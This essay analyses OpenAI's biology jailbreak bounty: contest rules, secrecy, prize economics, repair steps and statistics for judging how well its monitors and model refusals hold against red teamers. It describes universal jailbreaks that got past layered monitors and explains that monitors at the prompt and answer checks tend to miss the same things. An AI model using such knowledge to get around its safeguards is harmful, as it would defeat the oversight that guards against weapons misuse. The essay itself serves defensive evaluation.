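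Retries help only when failure is partly random. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. With three tries at each question, the chance of success on the uneven list rises from 9% to 27%. But if a monitor detects the prompt every time, more tries don't help.

An attacker can retry as well, so a contest that allowed no retries would understate the danger of a jailbreak. But each failed attempt may draw attention to a real attacker's account. In the Gray Swan tests, OpenAI's system blocked participants about once every four messages. The moderation condition may therefore act as an unstated limit on retries, since a contestant could try again after an ordinary refusal from the model, but a block by the monitor might spoil the run.

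A shorter list also gives weaker evidence that a winning prompt is universal. If the questions were a random sample of all dangerous questions, and the prompt got answers to all ten on the first try, OpenAI could be 95% confident that it worked on at least 74% of dangerous questions. With five out of five, the figure is 55%. Both figures would be too high if the contestant had adjusted the prompt to fit the list.

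### A pass mark or a score

OpenAI's strict test for the main prize suits a contest because everyone knows the target, staff can reproduce a winning result, and OpenAI doesn't have to argue over the value of hundreds of slightly harmful answers. The test also fits the threat OpenAI worries about, an attacker who can keep asking.

An average success rate can hide an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak. The 277 reports on the Gray Swan platform came from 28,367 attempts, a success rate of 0.98%. If only one of those attempts had succeeded, but it had produced a prompt that worked on everything, the rate would have been 0.004% and the safeguards would have looked far better.

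A strict test reveals almost nothing except whether someone won. If nobody wins, the public result is the same whether the best prompt got answers to two questions or nine. Comparing rounds doesn't help much, because OpenAI changed the model, the product and the number of questions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If one round had a winner and the other did not, nobody outside OpenAI could say why.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how a graded test can reveal more than a pass-or-fail one. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then scored the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened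 them. A contest that required success on every task would have counted the jailbreak as a failure both times, so it would not have revealed the original weakness or the improvement.

These were cyber tasks, which a computer can often grade. Grading answers about biology takes specialists and is less certain, as the two mistakes among the 60 Gray Swan examples show. A score can also seem more precise than it is. Nine answers might be nearly as dangerous as ten, or almost useless if the missing one concerns a step the attacker can't get past.

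OpenAI could use both kinds of test without changing the prize. Its outside red teaming of GPT-5.6 already had two stages. An attack first had to produce forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks to see how much it could do. For the bounty, the company could record how many questions each serious attempt cleared and whether the model or the monitor stopped it. It may well do this privately, since it needs some basis for its discretionary awards. If it published the number of attempts and the best score, outsiders would learn much more than whether somebody won, without seeing any question or prompt.

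## Who may take part, under what secrecy and for what reward

Only people OpenAI has accepted can try the challenge. OpenAI invites biology red teamers it already trusts and considers applications from others. In 2025, it asked for experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so a skilled jailbreaker with no training in biology could apply.

### Getting in

Applicants in 2025 submitted their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. They could bring collaborators, but everyone had to have an existing ChatGPT account and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

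Applicants could describe at most a general method in their 150-word plans, because space was short and OpenAI had not published the questions. That was probably enough to separate people who had an approach from people who hoped to find one by chance. But rejected applicants had revealed the outline of an idea and received nothing in return. By July 2026, OpenAI no longer required a plan and asked only for name, affiliation and experience.

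OpenAI doesn't explain why applicants need an account. It probably has to know which accounts belong to contestants so that it doesn't ban them as attackers. An account with some history may also help OpenAI check who an applicant is.

Applicants to the early rounds had little time. For ChatGPT agent they had twelve days, up to the day testing began. For GPT-5 they nominally had three weeks, but OpenAI published its call only ten days before the deadline. In the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI took applications for two months, admitted people in groups, and kept considering those it had first passed over. This let more people in, but latecomers were at a disadvantage in a race for one prize, since someone admitted at the June deadline would have started eight weeks after testing began. The current programme has no application deadline, and people who applied for GPT-5.5 don't have to apply again.

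### Whom the selection leaves out

OpenAI has good reason to vet participants. A winner ends up with answers that OpenAI considers dangerous and a prompt that will produce more of them, so OpenAI would rather that person be someone it has identified and put under contract. Limiting the list of contestants also makes it easier to tell their attempts from real attacks.

OpenAI may turn away good jailbreakers who have no affiliation or track record. A person who finds a universal biological jailbreak outside the programme has few ways to be paid for it. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for other safety problems in March, it excluded jailbreaks and told interested researchers to apply for the special contests. Other companies rarely invite them either. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies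 that sell AI products. Jailbreaks came up in the policies eleven times, and only three companies accepted them as eligible reports.

Company-run selection can also favour people with connections. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. This evidence comes from informal conversations and predates the bio bounty, so it doesn't show that OpenAI chose contestants this way. Still, inviting people from a list of trusted red teamers will tend to bring back the same people.

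As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities, government bodies or nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Each organization would authorize its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. They cite as a precedent the University of Michigan's role as intermediary for researchers who wanted Meta's user data. A similar arrangement for the bounty would need an intermediary able to judge biosecurity risks, which would narrow the choice.

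OpenAI prefers testers it has worked with before. It explains in the GPT-5.6 card that testers who return for several launches already know its safeguards and categories of forbidden content, and build on their earlier attacks. It gave the four private red-teaming organizations that tested GPT-5.6 special access that let them read the monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled a message.

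The UK AI Security Institute has had even deeper access. OpenAI says it gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off parts of the defence so that the institute could attack other parts separately.

OpenAI doesn't promise bounty contestants access to the monitor's reasoning. They will probably find fewer weaknesses per hour without it, but they are a better stand-in for a real attacker, who can't read that reasoning either.

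### A public programme with private entry

OpenAI has called its bio bug bounties both public and private. In the ChatGPT agent card, it described the contest as "a public bug bounty program" for selected researchers. In March 2026, when it announced its public safety bounty, it listed the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 contests among its "private bug bounty campaigns". In April it again described a bio bounty, the GPT-5.5 round, as a public program for selected researchers. In July it made the bio bounty an "ongoing private program".

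OpenAI published the prizes and the main rules, and anyone could apply. But it chose the contestants and kept the questions and the work confidential.

Security companies often use "private" to mean a more secretive kind of programme. Piao and colleagues found ten AI companies with programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. The 2025 contests weren't private in that sense, because OpenAI named the model and described the challenge. The current programme is closer to it, since changes to its scope may not be public. The new label changes little for people who want to take part, because applications are still open.

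### Permission to attack

Accepted contestants have permission to attempt jailbreaks, which other researchers may lack. AI companies generally forbid users to jailbreak their models. This deters some criminals but also puts honest researchers at risk.

Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Some researchers therefore avoided the most dangerous subjects or waited to see what happened to those who went first.

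Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test a system in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects these researchers' accounts from suspension and lets them appeal if the company suspends one wrongly. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its own legal safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the group thought its limits were still unclear.

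Such clauses have since become fairly common in company disclosure policies that address AI. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of those policies, compared with 18% of policies that did not mention AI.

In its public calls for the bio bounty, OpenAI does not promise contestants protection from bans or lawsuits. The private agreement or the bounty platform presumably deals with this, since it would make no sense to invite people to attack a model and then ban or sue them for it. A contestant might still reasonably want to know whether permission covers practice on questions outside the official list, and whether it ends on the day testing closes.

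### What the NDA covers

In every call from July 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI applied the NDA to all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. In July 2026, OpenAI again required an NDA but did not repeat the list. The agreement is not public. The calls give no end date for confidentiality and no exception for contestants who win nothing.

These four kinds of material carry very different risks:

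| Material | Danger in publishing it | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | High until OpenAI fixes the weakness, then lower, though variants may still work | Other developers can't try the attack on their own models |
| Model answers | Some may stay dangerous for good | Outside biologists can't judge whether the answers deserved to count |
| Findings | Low for success rates and general lessons, higher for technical detail | Nobody can check OpenAI's account of the results |
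| Communications | Usually low, unless they describe an attack | Outsiders can't see how OpenAI handled a disputed entry |

The case for secrecy rests mainly on the jailbreak prompts and the model's answers. Anyone could copy a published universal jailbreak and use it the same day, without the skill it took to find it. Publishing the answers might be worse, because useful weapons advice would stay dangerous even after OpenAI fixed the model. OpenAI applies the same principle to its own reporting. The ChatGPT agent system card is a public summary of an internal report, and it omits details that could help attackers.

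The NDA's blanket rule also has the advantage that contestants know what they may disclose. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had no agreed norms on whether to publish their methods, their prompts or only their conclusions. Some shared their results only with close contacts.

### What the secrecy costs

The agreement makes the bounty weaker as public evidence. If OpenAI announced that nobody had won, a contestant who disagreed could not publish the prompt, answers or correspondence needed to settle the dispute. Contestants could not confirm a favourable result either, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how its safeguards performed.

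It also makes it hard to find out what contestants think of the terms, since their dealings with OpenAI are covered too.

Academic researchers who spend weeks on the challenge and win nothing can't publish the work as a paper, because the non-disclosure agreement covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. Failed attempts can be useful to science because they show which kinds of attack a defence has withstood.

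Other developers also lose out, because a weakness in one company's model sometimes exists in another's. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a flaw that affects many AI systems at once a "universal flaw". A universal jailbreak, by contrast, works on many questions but perhaps only on one model, though it could also be a universal flaw.

A research team compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. It found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Anyone who finds a flaw and wants to warn every affected company therefore has to fill in a separate form for each one. A contestant in OpenAI's bounty would break the nondisclosure agreement by doing this, unless the agreement contains an exception that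 OpenAI hasn't made public.

How much a jailbreak matters to other developers depends on what it defeats. One that confuses OpenAI's own monitor may be useless against another company's, but one that exploits a weakness common to how developers train models to refuse could affect all of them. Finding out would require testing the jailbreak on the other models, which OpenAI would have to do itself or let someone else do.

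OpenAI's ordinary channel for security flaws is less strict about secrecy. Longpre and colleagues' comparison lists it among nine systems that allow public disclosure.

### Between silence and full publication

Software companies and outside researchers have argued for decades about publishing flaws, and the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines this as a process in which the finder tells the company first and the public learns of the flaw only after the company has had enough time to deal with it. Longpre and colleagues included this in their proposed safe harbour, under which researchers would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for as long as publishing them would be illegal.

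A fixed period before publication suits software better than biology. After 90 days a software company has often shipped a fix, and publication mostly hurts customers who haven't installed it. In the same time, OpenAI may have blocked one version of a jailbreak while similar versions still work, and the model's answers could be as dangerous as they were at the start.

OpenAI could instead set different rules for different kinds of material. It could keep the answers secret permanently, and the prompts secret for as long as variants still worked. It could let contestants publish how many questions they cleared, how long it took and whether the model or the monitor stopped them, since none of that would help an attacker much.

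OpenAI already publishes results of this kind from other confidential tests. The GPT-5.6 card reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing so far, often within hours, and expected to find more like them. The card discloses this important weakness in the safeguards without including any of the prompts.

Researchers can warn other developers without publishing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would pass reports to the organizations concerned. Companies and agencies would subscribe to labels. Meta, for example, might receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models. Longpre and colleagues built an open-source form that lets the finder of a flaw choose which developers and coordinating bodies receive a single report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. Longpre's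 team acknowledges that gathering flaw reports in one place creates a target for attackers, so the form doesn't store them centrally.

For biological jailbreaks, sharing with a much smaller group would be enough. OpenAI could pass a working attack to the security teams at a few other leading developers, or allow the finder to. It may already do so privately. The warning would help its rivals, but it would also protect OpenAI, because a rival's model that helps somebody build a weapon endangers everyone.

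### The prizes

| Terms announced | First or main prize | All questions, using several prompts | Partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2025 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first team | At OpenAI's discretion |
| April 2026 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | No fixed prize | At OpenAI's discretion |
| July 2026 | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | No fixed prize | At OpenAI's discretion |

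The $10,000 prize was for a team that could get all ten answers but needed more than one jailbreak. OpenAI removed this prize for GPT-5.5 without giving a reason. The change fits the company's emphasis on universal jailbreaks, but an attacker who has a working prompt for every step doesn't need the prompts to be the same. The smaller prize rewarded people for revealing such a set of prompts, and any reward for doing so is now at OpenAI's discretion.

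OpenAI has wide discretion over awards for partial wins. For the GPT-5.5 round, it listed the possible value of an award as $0 to $25,000 and did not define a partial win. Flexible awards let the company pay for discoveries its rules didn't anticipate. However, contestants can't estimate what an incomplete result is worth, and the NDA probably prevents them from comparing awards.

OpenAI's calls for the bio bounty give no response time, and earlier research on software bounties suggests this could cause trouble. Piao and colleagues note that bug hunters regularly complain of slow replies, limited feedback and disputes over how serious a flaw is. Of the policies in their sample that mention AI, 65% contain commitments on matters such as response times.

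In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the main prize for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, again without giving a reason. Contestants working on GPT-5.5 had 18 days left to win the larger prize. The new amount is still below the top reward in OpenAI's ordinary security bounty.

### What a chance at the prize is worth

A prize of $25,000 sounds generous for one prompt, but most contestants will not win it. Suppose there are 40 entrants of equal ability, each of them works for 60 hours, and there is a 25% chance that anyone wins. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gives no such figures in its calls. The average value of taking part is:

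Value per entrant = P(someone wins) × prize ÷ number of entrants

This comes to 0.25 × $25,000 ÷ 40, or about $156 for 60 hours' work. The hourly rate is $2.60. Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of what matters:

| Case | Value per entrant | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 equal entrants, $25,000 prize | $156 | $2.60 |
| The same with a $50,000 prize | $313 | $5.21 |
| 80 equal entrants, $25,000 prize | $137 | $2.28 |
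| One strong entrant with a 10% chance of winning, $25,000 prize | $2,500 | $41.67 |

Doubling the prize still leaves an average entrant with very little. The prize would have to be $480,000 for entrants to average $50 an hour. The contest makes financial sense mainly for people who have good reason to think they are much better than the other entrants, or who can do the work in far less than 60 hours.

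The third row assumes that each person's chance of finding a jailbreak stays the same and that people succeed or fail independently. With twice as many people searching, the chance that someone finds one rises from 25% to 44%. Each entrant loses about $20 in expected winnings, while OpenAI gets a much more thorough search for the same maximum payment. This favors admitting more people, as long as OpenAI can vet them and read their reports.

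Removing the $10,000 second prize also lowered an entrant's expected winnings. Suppose there was a 40% chance that some team would clear the list with several prompts, which is easier than doing it with one. The second prize would then have added $100 to the value of each place, for a total of $256, and removing it would have cut that value by about two fifths. OpenAI shortened the list to five questions at the same time. That may have made up for the loss, but only if it raised the chance of someone winning the main prize from 25% to 41%.

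The contest costs OpenAI little. In the first example, it gets 2,400 hours of skilled work for an average payment of $6,250, plus the cost of running the programme. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used 700,000 GPU hours. At an assumed $1 per hour, that would have cost $700,000, fourteen times the $50,000 prize.

### The second person to find a jailbreak

An ordinary bug bounty usually rewards only the first person to report a particular bug, but someone who finds a different bug can still be paid. OpenAI's rules for 2025 and for the GPT-5.5 round were harsher because they promised the main prize only for the first universal jailbreak of any kind.

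A race gives contestants every reason to report a success at once, and it caps what OpenAI will have to pay in main prizes. But after the first win, the others have no guaranteed reward for continuing. Many will stop if OpenAI tells them that the prize has gone, and if it doesn't, they may spend weeks competing for money that somebody else has already won.

OpenAI needs those later discoveries because fixing one jailbreak doesn't necessarily stop another that works differently, and an attacker could find the second one.

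The rule could encourage people to withhold a discovery. Testing of GPT-5 began seven weeks after testing of ChatGPT agent, with the same monitors. A contestant who came second in the first round had a reason to keep quiet about the jailbreak, hope that OpenAI's repair missed it, and try it on the next model for another $25,000 prize. Teams also had little reason to share ideas while competing for a single prize.

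In July 2026, OpenAI offered the $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and dropped the word "first". Perhaps every new jailbreak now earns the full amount, which would suit a programme with no closing date. Or perhaps OpenAI only shortened the announcement and gives participants the full rule.

If OpenAI paid for every jailbreak, someone could submit ten slightly reworded versions of the same attack and be paid for each. OpenAI would need a way to decide whether two attacks are different. One sensible test is whether the fix for the first also stops the second.

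### Reasons to take part besides money

Some people report flaws without being paid. Piao and colleagues found that about 16% of the AI companies in their sample ran formal programmes that accept reports without paying for them, while 40% offered rewards. Unpaid programmes can give researchers public recognition and some legal protection. Earlier studies found, however, that bounties increase the number of reports.

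A contestant in the bio bounty may want to prevent an attack or simply enjoy a hard puzzle. The contest also gives researchers a legitimate way to test defences without risking their accounts. OpenAI likes to return to red teamers it knows, so a strong entry might lead to an invitation to a later round or to paid testing before a launch.

Security researchers normally gain much of their reward from a bounty in reputation, but the NDA takes much of that away. OpenAI's calls don't make clear whether winners may say publicly that they won. Someone who tests AI systems for a living can still use the contest to meet a potential client, but a doctoral student or independent researcher who needs published work has much less reason to apply.

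## From a reported jailbreak to a fix, and what the results show

A contestant who completes the challenge has found a weakness that somebody else may already be using. OpenAI has to confirm the report, fix the weakness and check that the fix works. It set up its rapid remediation protocol for this when it released ChatGPT agent, and kept the protocol for GPT-5.

### How OpenAI repairs a jailbreak

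OpenAI describes the protocol briefly in the ChatGPT agent card. Bounty contestants submit jailbreaks, staff look for others on social media and elsewhere outside OpenAI's products, and the company searches its users' biological queries for signs of more. One team receives all of these and is responsible for the repair. Its work may include these steps:

1. Run the jailbreak again to see whether the result is reproducible.
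2. Confirm that the monitors missed it.
3. Patch the automated systems.
4. Update the content policy and the safety tests.
5. Work out whether the model needs retraining.

The team also holds regular reviews of all the weaknesses it knows about and what it did about them.

Reproducing a jailbreak can take several runs because a model's answers vary. Checking whether a monitor blocks the answer shows how urgent the problem is. If one does, the user never receives the answer, and OpenAI can improve the model's refusals later. Otherwise, attackers can use the jailbreak to get dangerous help until the team fixes it.

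Patching a monitor is probably the quickest fix because the monitors are separate from the model. Retraining the model takes longer and can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. When expert testers got worrying answers from ChatGPT agent before its release, OpenAI either changed its moderation or the product, or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

After fixing a jailbreak, OpenAI can reuse it as a test. In 2025, OpenAI scored its reasoning monitor on difficult examples that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. The newer version still missed some dangerous content, but OpenAI does not say whether that content came from old jailbreaks or from borderline cases. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and reports no material regressions, meaning that old attacks had not started working again to any significant degree.

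In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI adds retesting to the procedure. Retesting can go wrong, as it did during the GPT-5.5 launch. After the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

OpenAI's public description of the protocol gives no deadline for any step. The company released GPT-5 while it was still patching the one jailbreak that had got past every layer and still working on some of the weaknesses FAR.AI had reported. By September 2026, OpenAI had a round-the-clock rapid-response programme and was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. A shared scale would help a team with several open reports decide which jailbreak to fix first.

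Even a fast repair can't take back a dangerous answer that an attacker has already saved. OpenAI's list of steps does not include searching old conversations for uses of a newly reported jailbreak, though its staff may well do this.

### What OpenAI has published about the contests

In its bounty announcements, OpenAI does not say how many people have taken part, how many jailbreaks they have submitted, whether anyone has won, or how much it has paid.

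When OpenAI announced the new contest in the GPT-5.5 system card, it explained the purpose but gave no results from 2025, although testing of ChatGPT agent had begun almost nine months earlier. OpenAI doesn't mention the bounty in the biology or safeguards sections of the GPT-5.6 card, which came out the day it doubled the prize, or in the safeguards section of the GPT-6 Astra card.

The prize for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was probably still unclaimed on 9 July 2026, when OpenAI raised it to $50,000. The round was ten weeks old by then, and its original terms offered the main prize only for the first universal jailbreak. OpenAI would have had little reason to raise a prize that somebody had already won, unless it had also decided to pay later winners. This is only a small clue, and it has no bearing on the 2025 rounds.

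### The tests before release

OpenAI has published much more about the testing it arranged before its launches than about the bounties, and that testing provides the best public numbers on how well its biological safeguards resist skilled attackers.

| Model and testers | Effort | Result | Inside information | Safeguards in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent: 16 red teamers with biosafety-related PhDs | Not stated | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk thresholds | None mentioned | Trained model, early monitors |
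| ChatGPT agent: FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial weaknesses | None mentioned | Several layers, not listed |
| ChatGPT agent: UK AI Security Institute | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks | Monitors' reasoning, policy text | Prototypes, starting with o3 |
| GPT-5: 19 red teamers with biology PhDs | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, 3 practically useful for weapons | None mentioned | Trained model, prototype monitors |
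| GPT-5: Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 good reports | None mentioned | Trained model; OpenAI checked a sample against the monitor |
| GPT-5: FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | No complete bypass with high-quality answers | None mentioned | API safeguards |
| GPT-5: UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model, one past every layer | Monitor design and reasoning, content policy | Prototypes |

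The 16 experts who tested ChatGPT agent had all worked on earlier biosafety campaigns for OpenAI. Each chose a rubric that represented part of the attack path and tried to score as high as possible on it. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious.

The 16 reports, out of 179, show that experts could still get worrying material out of an early version, though an unstated number of the 16 may have turned out to be allowed content. That proportion, 9%, can't be treated as a failure rate, because the experts reported only what they thought worth reporting and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts failed. OpenAI also doesn't say how many hours the experts spent, so readers can't tell how hard they had to work.

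FAR.AI found three weaknesses in ChatGPT agent, each of which let an attacker get past some of the defences but not all of them. It was most concerned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, because there might be little left to stop an attacker who defeated that monitoring. FAR.AI still preferred this approach to checking only the final answer, since the reasoning gives a monitor more information. It also found ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

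For GPT-5, OpenAI does give the hours, and the 19 biologists produced a report about every eight hours. About half of them had substantial experience attacking OpenAI's models through the API, while the rest came from computational biology. They shared their discoveries in a chat channel, so an attacker working alone would probably be slower.

OpenAI concluded that the monitor "would have" blocked the three practically useful reports. This is weaker evidence than a live test, in which a blocked attacker can change the prompt and try again. The same is true of the Gray Swan sample, which OpenAI also checked afterwards.

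Two further campaigns compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. In one, red teamers tried to produce harmful conversations with both models and judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%. In the other, they tried to get the most complete answers on ten weapons rubrics. The two models' answers were similarly complete, though o3's were often slightly more so. The new training seems to have helped somewhat, but GPT-5 still relied heavily on its monitors against determined experts.

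The institute was the only team to get past every layer of GPT-5's defences without making the answers worse, and it knew the most about those defences. Its success shows that a vulnerability existed and that GPT-5 was protected partly because outsiders did not know how to find it. Ordinary attackers lack the institute's knowledge, which may be reassuring, but one with months to spend might find the vulnerability by trial and error. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's American counterpart, also tested the safeguards of both models, but OpenAI reports only the institute's jailbreaks.

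OpenAI gave fewer numbers for biology in 2026. In the GPT-5.5 card, it describes tests by expert red teamers but doesn't say how many red teamers there were, how long they worked or how many jailbreaks they found. It says only that the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks it had verified. SecureBio studied GPT-5.5's biological abilities before launch but did not systematically test its resistance to jailbreaks, and was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

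For GPT-5.6, four private organizations tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything they found, but it does not say how many of the findings concerned biology.

### How hard the next jailbreak will be

OpenAI patched all seven of the institute's attacks on ChatGPT agent. AI Lab Watch objects to this sort of evidence because patching each attack doesn't show how hard it would be to find the next one. The institute might have needed an afternoon or a year to find an eighth.

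The time needed to find each new jailbreak would be more informative. If the first takes 5 hours, the fourth 50 and the seventh 300, the fixes are eliminating the easy attacks. If all seven take about 5 hours, OpenAI is probably fixing individual prompts while the underlying weakness remains. OpenAI does not give times for the seven attacks.

The institute's cyber tests come closest to a series of results across successive models. The institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards in between. The repairs do not seem to have made jailbreaks much harder to find. However, the cyber safeguards differ from the biological ones, and the institute again had inside access.

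OpenAI could also compare what separate teams find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation gives a rough number of jailbreaks:

Estimated total = found by team A × found by team B ÷ found by both

Suppose the institute finds seven jailbreaks and bounty contestants find six, including three the institute had already found. The estimated total is 7 × 6 ÷ 3 = 14. The two teams have found ten different jailbreaks, so about four remain. If they had only one in common, the estimated total would be 42, with about 30 still to find.

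The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. The method also requires a rule for when two prompts count as the same jailbreak. Still, a bounty is a good source of a second list, and OpenAI could publish the overlap without revealing any prompts.

### What a contest without a winner would show

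An announcement from OpenAI that nobody had won a round would be more reassuring if many people had tried hard to win, using a wide range of methods.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If there are N independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with N failures, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

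(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is good once N is larger than about 30.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An attempt should mean one person's whole effort, since the worry is that some attacker will eventually succeed. Counting every message as an attempt would inflate N and make the safeguards look nearly perfect. If 40 contestants each spent several weeks on the challenge and failed, the chance of success for a similar person could still be 7.2%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the next 20 people would succeed is 78%. A contest of that size could show that a universal jailbreak is hard for one person to find, but not that a modest number of attackers would all fail.

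The rule also applies to hours if testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate. If a team searches for T hours without success, the average time to find one could be as short as T/3. FAR.AI's 40 hours with ChatGPT agent are compatible with an average of 13 hours for a complete bypass. The biologists who spent 380 hours on GPT-5 found nothing useful that would have got past the monitor, which is compatible with an average of 127 hours. That is about three weeks of full-time work, and attackers in OpenAI's threat model persist for weeks or months.

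The same rule applies to the Gray Swan sample, where the monitor would have blocked all 58 genuine jailbreaks. If those 58 had been a random sample, as many as a dozen of the 277 could still have got through. OpenAI instead took ten from each of six groups, so the true limit could be somewhat different.

These estimates assume that attempts are independent, but contestants read the same papers, know many of the same tricks and may have worked together on earlier campaigns. The 277 Gray Swan reports, for instance, contained only six distinct jailbreaks. If 40 contestants had only five different ideas, their failures would count as closer to five attempts than 40, and the upper limit would rise from 7.2% to 45%.

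This is a reason to recruit people with different backgrounds, even if some are less skilled, because another expert who tries what the others have tried adds very little.

The upper limit also applies only to people who resemble the contestants and attack in the same way, within the contest's rules.

### Reading the silence

OpenAI has not said whether anyone won, so the bounty does not support even these modest conclusions. Its silence is consistent with no winner, a winner bound by the NDA, or very few entrants.

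Whether silence is a bad sign depends on how OpenAI would behave in each case. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone has won a round. Suppose too that OpenAI would keep quiet about a win 80% of the time, but about a round without a winner only 50% of the time, because the second would be good publicity. The chance of a win, given silence, is then:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 41%

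With these invented numbers, OpenAI's silence raises the estimated chance that someone won only from 30% to 41%. If OpenAI were equally likely to stay silent whether or not anyone had won, the estimate would stay at 30%.

OpenAI's record suggests that the difference is small. The company has published both flattering results and embarrassing ones, such as the institute's repeated success against its cyber safeguards. It may treat everything about the bounty as confidential. In that case, its silence is weak evidence that anyone has won, but it also means that the bounty can't be used as proof that the safeguards hold.

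Outsiders could do the calculations above with only the number of contestants, their total hours, the number of distinct approaches and the number of wins. Anthropic has published hours and results for its own jailbreak contests.

### How robust the 2026 models are

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim rests partly on a fixed set of attack prompts, which OpenAI ran against the models without monitors or other outside safeguards. The scores show how often each model refused to give unsafe help with biology:

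| Model | High-risk biology | Severe biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% |

OpenAI had other AI models write this test's prompts, with instructions to break its GPT models, so the older models' low scores are unsurprising. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10% on this test but 94% on OpenAI's ordinary test of severe biology prompts, so a model's score depends heavily on who wrote the prompts. These results alone don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no resistance or that Astra solved the problem.

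Astra's high scores may overstate its resistance to jailbreaks, because OpenAI trained it against automated attackers and it might have learned to recognize their style. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used in training. It also tried attackers that adapt over several messages, and Astra again did better than earlier models. These checks make a real improvement likely, but they don't show how well Astra would resist a person with a new idea, which is what a bounty tests.

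GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that followed on 22 September, are clearly weaker against attacks. In this test, Luna failed to refuse more than a quarter of them. OpenAI treats Luna as High capability in biology too, so an attacker who can't break Astra has an easier, though less capable, target.

The monitors seem to have changed less. In offline tests, the reasoning monitor for Astra performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 87.7% of dangerous biology when it checked prompts, 89.7% when it checked answers, and 94.8% overall. If the overall figure counts anything caught at either point, the two checks tend to miss the same things, because together they missed 5.2%, while independent checks with the same rates would miss only 1.3%. A jailbreak that hides the meaning of a request from one check may well hide it from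 the other.

The four private organizations that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. These required an attack to get the model to do things the policy forbids without making it much less capable. The testers could see which safeguard had blocked them, so their failure is better evidence than the same failure by bounty contestants would be. But OpenAI does not say how many hours they spent, and it explains the criteria in detail only for cybersecurity, so there is no way to put an upper limit on the success rate for biology.

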